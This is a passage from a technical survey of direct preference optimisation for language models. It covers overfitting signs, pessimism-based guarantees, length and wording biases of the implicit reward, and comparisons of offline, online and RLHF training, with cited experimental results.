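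This is good evidence that preventing every fall is too strict. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a budget that lets the chosen response's log-probability fall by a set amount δ before a penalty applies. The developer still has to find a good δ by experiment, and the average over many responses doesn't show whether the ones gaining probability are better or worse.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing their probability down. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the usual pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%. By six epochs, the win rates had fallen to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with Claude. Training on the rejected responses first can therefore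 improve the model after DPO, although these tests used small models and long training.

### Guarantees based on pessimism

Other remedies rely on *pessimism*, which means treating a response as worse when the data contain little evidence about it. They come with proofs that the policy will avoid wrongly giving high probability to such responses.

These proofs measure coverage with a number called *concentrability*. For a given policy π and a data source $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, it is

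$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

If a policy splits its probability equally between two responses that each make up 10% of the data, C is 5. If it always produces a response that makes up 0.01% of the data, C is 10,000. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest C of any policy, while a pessimistic method's guarantee depends only on the C of the policy it is compared with. The pessimistic method is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

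*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that an SFT term can provide this kind of pessimism. The paper looks for the policy that does best against a reward model chosen to fit the labels well but score the policy's responses as low as possible relative to a baseline policy's. The policy then gains nothing from responses whose rewards the data leave uncertain.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. If a policy raises a response's probability from 0.01% to 5%, that response adds only about 0.3 nats to the KL divergence, but it adds about 25 to the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in probability. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO by adding the policy-to-reference ratio to its logarithm. To give a response a lead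 of 20β in implicit reward over one whose probability hasn't changed, DPO must make it 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the modified method must make it only about 18 times as likely.

Both proofs require information about where the responses came from. Developers often don't have this, because many public datasets contain responses from proprietary models whose probabilities are not available. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which is designed to avoid this requirement. PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, with an adjustment for each prompt, and rescales the results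 to add up to 1.

Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 38% and 2%. Without the adjustment, taking the lower probability for each response gives 50%, 10% and 2%, which rescale to 81%, 16% and 3%. The combination almost eliminates C because only one policy gave it a high probability. If both policies had wrongly given C a high probability, the method would have kept it.

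All three proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true rewards are bounded. They differ in their other assumptions:

| Method | Source of the responses | Policies covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term | must cover a known baseline policy well | convex families that can represent the ideal policy |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | must be the reference model | general families that can represent the ideal policy |
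| PEPO | can be unknown | only those with a separate probability for each response |

PEPO's last condition rules out real language models. Its guarantee also requires data that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and the proof requires more policies as that number rises. For 20-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, the proof would require more than 1,500 policies, although two or three were enough in the experiments.

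Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best epoch, the Llama model's win rate was 76% when trained with PEPO, 71% with the chi-squared method and 70% with the SFT term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. The conditions of the two competing methods' proofs were not met, because other models had written UltraFeedback's responses. PEPO's were not met either, because it was used to train real language models, so its results are evidence that combining policies works in practice but don't confirm the theorem. Combining policies also makes generation slower than with a single DPO model, and splitting the data too finely made the 7-billion-parameter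 models worse.

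## Signs of overfitting in DPO training runs

Researchers use "overfitting" to describe several different failures in DPO runs. A policy may memorise the labels of individual pairs, rely on surface features such as length and wording, or lose abilities that the preference data don't cover. Poor data, a high learning rate or a biased judge can cause many of the same symptoms, and few experiments rule out all three.

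### Near-perfect training accuracy in Zephyr

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the company Hugging Face, fitted its training labels almost perfectly and still kept improving. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe how they trained it. They ran one epoch of SFT on about 200,000 synthetic conversations, then DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the implicit reward ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Training for three epochs nevertheless gave better chat scores than training for one:

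| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT and one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT and three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Both results can be true because training accuracy only measures which response has the higher implicit reward. Fitting 64,000 labels uses very little of a 7-billion-parameter network's capacity, and the changes that fit one odd label may hardly affect answers to other prompts. The updates also shrink as the policy fits the labels, so in later epochs they come mostly from pairs that the policy hasn't yet separated well.

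Training accuracy is also easy to misread because training software usually records it on each batch just before updating the policy. During the first epoch every pair is new, so the figure is close to held-out accuracy. Memorisation becomes visible only in the second epoch, when the pairs repeat.

The chat scores are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4 judged both tests and had also scored the UltraFeedback responses. A policy that learns GPT-4's preferences will score well even where people would disagree with GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own output. They also found that extra DPO epochs did harm the model if SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

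### More passes over the same pairs

Later experiments with repeated data did find a decline. Barla and colleagues saw a drop after a few epochs on UltraFeedback with every starting model, including two from the team behind Zephyr. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss picked a worse checkpoint than stopping at the highest win rate. The Zephyr runs lasted three epochs, so they may have ended before the decline began. The learning rate matters too, as the Tülu 3 developers found when they made three passes over the same dataset.

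*POET* (2025) reports a decline that began at about the start of the second pass through the dataset. The policies rewrote prompts for image generators, and each round of DPO used 10,000 of about 60,000 samples. All the quality measures improved for the first six rounds, which covered the dataset once. After that, the images became less attractive, but their match to the text kept improving. Overfitting may be a cause, but a policy that had only memorised its pairs probably wouldn't keep improving on one measure, so the decline looks at least partly like a trade-off between attractiveness and matching the text.

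More training can hurt performance even when the additional pairs are new. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO did worse when trained on the full dataset than on 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as the cause but doesn't test this. Drift from the reference model is just as plausible, because it also increases over a longer run.

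*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* makes the clearest attempt to separate overfitting in the loss from a decline in response quality. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data for five epochs, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss fell and then rose, which is the classic pattern of overfitting. In a single epoch with the same settings, the win rate rose and then fell while the test loss was still improving, so the responses got worse before the loss showed any overfitting.

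They measured this win rate on prompts from the training set, where a policy that had merely memorised its data should do best. Poor generalisation to new prompts therefore can't explain the fall. The policy could get better at ranking the two given responses to a prompt while writing worse responses of its own to the same prompt. He and colleagues found the same split between ranking and writing on held-out pairs.

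Research on privacy offers a more direct test of memorised labels. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attacker who knows both responses in a pair and uses the trained model's probabilities to guess which one the annotator chose. The attacker then repeats the guess with a model that never saw the labels. The "memorization advantage" is how much more accurate the attacker is with the trained model. A model that had learned the annotators' general tastes would also help the attacker, so the test needs a comparison with held-out pairs from the same annotators.

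*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does, making it easier for outsiders to tell which pairs were in the training set. The theoretical argument relies on upper bounds for DPO's error, which include extra terms for new data. These bounds only limit how large the error can be, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the error is larger.

### Ranking accuracy

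The accuracy in these experiments is *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. The two can differ widely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports a ranking accuracy of 42% for Zephyr on a separate set of preference pairs, although its reward accuracy on its training pairs was nearly perfect.

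Length is part of the reason, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and people often choose the longer response. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raises Zephyr's figure to 54%, barely better than guessing. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40% without this adjustment and 53% with it on the same pairs, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. With perfect optimisation and accurate preference rates, Zephyr's unadjusted ranking accuracy would have been at least 90%.

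DPO has trouble correcting the reference model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is *c* nats higher than for the chosen one. The policy prefers the chosen response only once the margin exceeds *c*, which means that the loss on that pair must fall below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For *c* = 20 and β = 0.1, this loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. A difference of 20 nats is modest for long responses, since it averages 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens. In the five-epoch Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

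Low ranking accuracy is therefore closer to underfitting than to overfitting. Training until the policy ranks its preference pairs correctly would probably also make it memorise labels.

### Longer responses

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO exaggerates a small length bias in its data. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries at three values of β, and sampled 256 responses from each model. Chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summaries. The DPO models' responses were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them longer.

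The policy's responses were well outside the range of lengths in the training data, so it can't have copied their length from there. It had learned that longer responses were slightly better and extrapolated too far. Held-out pairs wouldn't expose this problem, or any other bias that annotators share.

To correct for length, Park and colleagues subtracted α points of reward for each token. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss becomes

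$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big)$$

If α = 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra terms add 0.5 before training starts. Length then accounts for part of the preference in the loss, so the pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

At the same β, the penalty shortened responses without significantly changing their win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Models trained with the penalty and a small β also had higher win rates than ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5 that wrote responses of the same length, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The smaller β also let the models drift further from the reference model, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole difference. The result still shows that DPO can improve responses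 without making them longer.

On the dialogue data at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled response length within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate peaked there, and after that only length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards long answers and then fails to learn subtler features. Length doesn't fully explain DPO's decline, because the later Pythia summarisation runs got worse even with a length penalty.

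They also found that the implicit reward had little or no length bias on the responses in the dataset, but that length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. Some of this effect arises because the reward sums log-ratios over tokens. Even so, checking the reward only on dataset responses would have missed this dependence on length.

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a different explanation. Each rejected response ends with an end-of-text token. When DPO lowers the probability of the response, it may also lower the probability of this token, so the policy stops later. But chosen responses contain the same token, so the net effect isn't obvious. Tracking the token's probability during training would test the idea. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the effect of length on the probabilities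 in the loss. Responses became 10% to 40% shorter while performance improved, which is further evidence that much of the extra length was useless.

### Rewards that depend on wording

If DPO overfits the wording of its training responses, its implicit reward should do worse than a separate reward model on unfamiliar text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

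On pairs from the training dataset, DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model were equally good, with the separate model winning 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the separate model won more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The separate model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the responses changed. These gaps are consistent but small. DPO trained for two epochs and the reward models for one, so repeated pairs may account for some of the difference.

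A DPO model whose reward ranks responses less accurately does not necessarily generate worse text. In the 2023 experiments, DPO's summaries of news articles outside the training distribution beat PPO's.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's hidden state at the end of the response. Responses with the same meaning tend to have similar hidden states, so they get similar scores even if they share no words. The implicit reward is instead computed from the probabilities of the response's tokens, and different wordings compete for probability. Making "I agree" more likely can therefore make "That's right" less likely, even though both express agreement. Similarly, "That's wrong" can become more likely when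 training lowers the probability of "I disagree".

One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The training data used four ways of agreeing as chosen responses and four ways of disagreeing as rejected ones. A separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward both ranked these wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the preference for almost every paraphrase.

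The gap was smaller on real preference data, and its size depended on what changed. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
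| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Sensitivity to wording is overfitting in the strict sense, because the policy has learned something about its training responses that doesn't hold for paraphrases of them. The fall from 97.2% to 51.5% on maths is the most striking case. But the implicit reward did better on maths and code after training on UltraFeedback, so it doesn't always generalise worse.

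Razin and colleagues also found that a policy doesn't have to learn to write good responses for its implicit reward to recognise them, so this can't be why the implicit reward is worse. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the separate reward model, although the policy couldn't write any correct routes.

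### Losses on other benchmarks

Preference training can also damage skills that the pairs don't test. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) took models that answer questions about images and trained them with DPO for one epoch to discourage descriptions of things not in the picture. The table gives scores before and after DPO on GQA and SEED, which test visual understanding, and on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation.

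| Model | Preference data | GQA | SEED | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | BPO, 180,000 pairs | 62.0 to 45.3 | 66.1 to 57.8 | 63.8 to 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | BPO, 180,000 pairs | 63.0 to 60.9 | 67.5 to 53.5 | 71.2 to 74.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | BPO, 180,000 pairs | 59.6 to 55.0 | 75.8 to 73.7 | 80.0 to 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VLFeedback, 10,000 pairs | 62.0 to 59.8 | 66.1 to 63.5 | 63.8 to 72.1 |
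| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-RLHF, 10,000 pairs | 62.0 to 60.7 | 66.1 to 64.5 | 63.8 to 68.7 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO overfits to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. They held out a tenth of the BPO data, sorted it by estimated difficulty, and found that the implicit reward grew faster on the easy pairs. This shows that the policy learned unevenly, but not that it memorised, because these pairs weren't in the training set.

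If easy pairs were the main cause, removing them should help. With 10%, 25% or 50% of them removed, GQA was higher than with ordinary DPO, at 53 to 56, but SEED was lower, at 50 to 52. The GQA improvement is hard to interpret because the ordinary DPO model in this comparison came from the team that built BPO, which may have trained it differently.

Their own method, DA-DPO, keeps all the pairs and multiplies β by a factor between 1 for the hardest and 2 for the easiest. This reduced the damage to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which scored 59.8 on GQA and 64.8 on SEED. But it also raises the average β by about half, which would normally keep the policy closer to its starting point. Running ordinary DPO at β = 0.3 instead of 0.2 would show how much of the benefit comes from treating easy and hard pairs differently.

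The data may also be a cause. The BPO dataset's rejected answers were made by deliberately weakening the image or inserting errors, and the losses were much smaller with the other two datasets. But those datasets were also 18 times smaller, so the difference could equally come from shorter training.

Results for text models are milder. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) tests Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks before and after DPO. When DPO started from the base version with SFT, the average score rose by 4.6 points and only one score fell, by 1.4. When it started from Meta's finished chat model, three scores fell, by as much as 4.8 points, and the average fell by 0.4. With an SFT term added to the loss function, the chat model's average rose by 1.7 instead. So DPO doesn't always damage other skills, but it may do more damage to a model that has already had extensive training.

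Sometimes the training settings clearly cause a drop in performance. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length for agents that handle simulated customer requests. One combination improved the scores on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent much worse at airline and retail tasks it could do before.

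### What to measure during a run

Held-out loss and reward accuracy can detect memorised labels, but they are poor guides to the quality of the policy's own responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a mathematical reason: a step that lowers the DPO loss need not raise the win rate, even though both may have the same optimum. The other problems need measurements of their own:

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
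|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on training pairs after an epoch, compared with held-out pairs | memorised labels |
| Reward accuracy on paraphrased held-out pairs | reliance on wording |
| Length of sampled responses, and win rate among responses of similar length | reliance on length |
| Win rate on training prompts, compared with new prompts | poor generalisation to new prompts |
| Scores on unrelated benchmarks, compared with the starting model | lost abilities |

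Tracking the probability of chosen responses also helps, although a small fall is normal. In the tool-calling experiments, whether this probability was above or below the reference model's was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or reward accuracy.

Developers can check for a biased judge by having a second judge, ideally a group of people, compare some of the same responses. To check the learning rate, they can repeat the run at a lower rate and compare the two policies at the same KL divergence. To test whether repetition itself does harm, they can compare two runs of equal length, such as three passes over 60,000 pairs and one pass over 180,000 pairs from the same source. If only the policy that saw repeated pairs gets worse, memorisation is the likely cause. If both get worse at a similar KL divergence, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't solve the problem.

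## Training on fixed pairs compared with training on fresh samples

RLHF differs from DPO mainly in that it trains a separate reward model and trains the policy on responses the policy has just written. Experiments since 2024 suggest that the fresh responses account for much of RLHF's advantage. In several tests, the DPO loss works about as well as reinforcement learning when the pairs come from the current policy. But those pairs need labels, so training on fresh data usually requires a reward model.

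### The same loss with fixed and fresh data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline training on a fixed set of pairs with online training on new pairs sampled from the current policy. They used the IPO loss for both, so the algorithm itself couldn't cause a difference.

The researchers based their set-up on Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments. They relabelled four public datasets using a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters, which predicts the better of two responses. The datasets were OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to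 label the fresh pairs. Online training therefore used no extra information from the gold model. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

The gold model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, for both kinds of training. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. Gao and colleagues' caution about comparing methods at equal KL divergence applies here, but comparing peak win rates doesn't require equal KL divergence.

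The tuning also favoured the offline runs, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for them but only one setting for online training. All the prompts came from the training data, so poor generalisation to new prompts can't explain the gap either.

### Five explanations for the gap

Online training covers a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset because the policy keeps changing. To test whether this explains its advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in the order they were generated reproduced the online run, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. But training on them in random order did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chat Arena. Since shuffling changed neither the responses nor the preference model's labels, these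 can't explain the whole gap between online and offline training. The policy seems to learn most from a pair when it is still likely to generate similar responses.

Using better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training. The researchers took pairs from a finished online policy with a very high win rate and labelled them with the gold model, but offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs from two later policies, so being close to the starting policy mattered more than response quality.

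The preference model ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies did. Its training accuracy was 70% to 90%, while theirs was about 70% at best. But among the offline runs, policies that ranked pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses even though they ranked the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time. They never train on one set of pairs for long enough to become good at ranking it. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that a DPO policy can get better at ranking while its own responses get worse.

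The researchers also replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy only to imitate the winning response. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets tested, but on Chat Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on shuffled pairs worked about as well as training on fresh ones, so the order of the pairs matters less when the policy is trained only to imitate.

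They also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. Larger policies reached higher peak performance at a similar KL divergence, as in the original RLHF experiments. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as policies grew, but it did not close. On two of three tasks, it shrank faster when offline training used the shuffled online pairs. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would eventually close, and the larger runs used smaller batches and fewer steps. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a larger policy doesn't make up for training on fixed data.

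### DPO and PPO in 2024

Two 2024 papers compared DPO with PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also included iterative DPO, which collects new pairs from the policy after each round of training.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
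| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

The first two tasks used Llama 2 7B, and the coding task used a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with ties for the rest. Iterative DPO narrowed the gap, with GPT-4 preferring PPO 36% of the time and iterative DPO 28%. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful.

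In the coding experiments, DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one epoch the model wrote meaningless code. Training on fresh samples didn't fully solve the problem. On APPS, another coding benchmark, iterative DPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. Both methods used labels from test cases, so errors in a learned reward model didn't cause the drop. However, when none of the model's five attempts passed the tests, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so some of the training data wasn't freshly sampled.

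PPO also needed careful tuning. A basic implementation with a batch size of 64 cut the same APPS score to 18.0%. The researchers reached 44.4% by rescaling the rewards, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, almost entirely because of one dataset, Chat Arena, where DPO had done unusually badly.

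The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although the score on school-level maths problems rose from 53 to 58.

### How online DPO works

Online DPO repeats the following steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
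2. Score them with a reward model, or check the answers if the task allows it.
3. Use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
4. Update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Iterative DPO samples responses for a whole dataset and trains on all the resulting pairs before sampling again. Developers often replace the reference model with the latest policy between rounds.

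Unlike offline DPO, online DPO requires generating text during training and, unless the answers are checkable, running a reward model. It still doesn't need PPO's critic, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as online DPO's main saving over PPO.

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method common in training for maths and coding, also avoids the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. GRPO with two responses per prompt is equivalent to online DPO, according to work cited in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026). The difference between DPO and reinforcement learning therefore depends more on where the responses come from than on the loss.

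### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they synchronised the policy that generates responses with the policy being trained. Offline DPO generates every response with the starting policy. Semi-online DPO synchronises the two policies at intervals, for example every 100 updates, and online DPO synchronises them after every update.

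They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths problems and on real chat prompts. A program checked the maths answers, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat responses. The offline runs used the same program and reward model for their labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of fresh responses better than the earlier ones. The table shows results on MATH-500 and on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

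| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

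Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both beat offline DPO by a wide margin. On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly out-of-date samples do little harm. The longer interval also saves time, because a developer can generate all the responses for the next 100 updates in parallel. On chat, training was too unstable with an interval of 100.

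The chat gap may be partly due to repetition. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 1,500 updates meant about 47 passes over them. Generating fresh responses on each pass would limit overfitting to any one pair, whereas an offline run reuses the same pairs. The researchers picked the best checkpoint from each run, which reduces overfitting but may not eliminate it. They also tested only one starting model.

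Online and semi-online training on maths also prevented most of the fall in the probability of chosen responses, and adding an SFT term to the loss in these runs brought no benefit. One reason may be that the policy had just written the chosen responses, so they were already likely.

Training on fresh samples didn't preserve skills outside the training data. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts raised the score to 57.3% and still improved chat performance.

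### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

A reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so it contains no extra information about what people want, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same set of rewards.

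Their experiments didn't match this theory. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for every run. They initialised the reward model from the same SFT model as the policy and trained it on the same pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. This raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points over offline DPO, with the same training settings and number of updates. One round of it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

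The researchers explain this result by arguing that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A fairly simple rule might be enough to detect that a summary has left out the main point, while a policy must be able to include it in every case. The reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and training on its judgements then limits the search to policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In best-of-n tests, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as ones of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.

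Swamy and colleagues then tested two cases where judging shouldn't be easier:

- When the summaries were only two words long, the extra round improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- When the score counted the words that a summary shared, in order, with a human-written one, the extra round brought no improvement. A judge then has to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it.

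These results support the explanation, but the two-word test could also be interpreted another way. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better.

In another of their experiments, the original pairs came from the SFT model itself, and GPT-4o labelled them. A reward-model round starting from the SFT model did no better than ordinary DPO, but a round starting from the finished DPO policy still helped. A reward model is therefore most useful when it is used to score responses that the original labels don't cover well.

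### When each method should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* which method has the better optimum when data is unlimited but the networks may be unable to represent the functions they need to.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal policy | equal | DPO at least as good |
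| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | either can win |

Fresh samples don't always help. If the policy is too limited but the reward model isn't, online DPO can end up with the same inferior policy as offline DPO. If both are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. The analysis assumes that online DPO gets labels based on true preferences, which most developers can't afford to collect for every new response.

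Small experiments with GPT-2-large agreed with the table. RLHF performed better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used an accurate reward model, while DPO performed better when they trained every layer and the reward model was weak. Shi and colleagues also cite the 2023 film-review experiment, in which DPO outperformed PPO, though a weak reward model can explain only part of that result.

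Their other result concerns limited data. Suppose a response has $d$ measurable features, but people care about only $k$ of them. With $n$ preference pairs, the error of the best reward-model estimator scales as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's scales as $d/n$. DPO needs more data because its policy has to learn, at each token, how good the possible endings are. That depends on what the reference model tends to write next, so the target is complicated even when the reward is simple.

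The gap may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features mattered. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, the formulas make DPO's error about 2.4 times larger, ignoring constants. Achieving the smaller error also requires finding the best set of $k$ features, which is hard to compute. For a practical estimator, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so on large datasets the guarantee is weaker than DPO's. But in the experiments, reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward did, and their advantage grew as the data shrank from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

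### How online training can go wrong

Online DPO relies on a learned reward model, so it brings back RLHF's original weakness. He and colleagues show that online DPO's objective approaches that of RLHF as the policy samples more responses, and that it inherits the reward model's errors. These errors can be much more common on unfamiliar text. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but on only 58.1% when they didn't.

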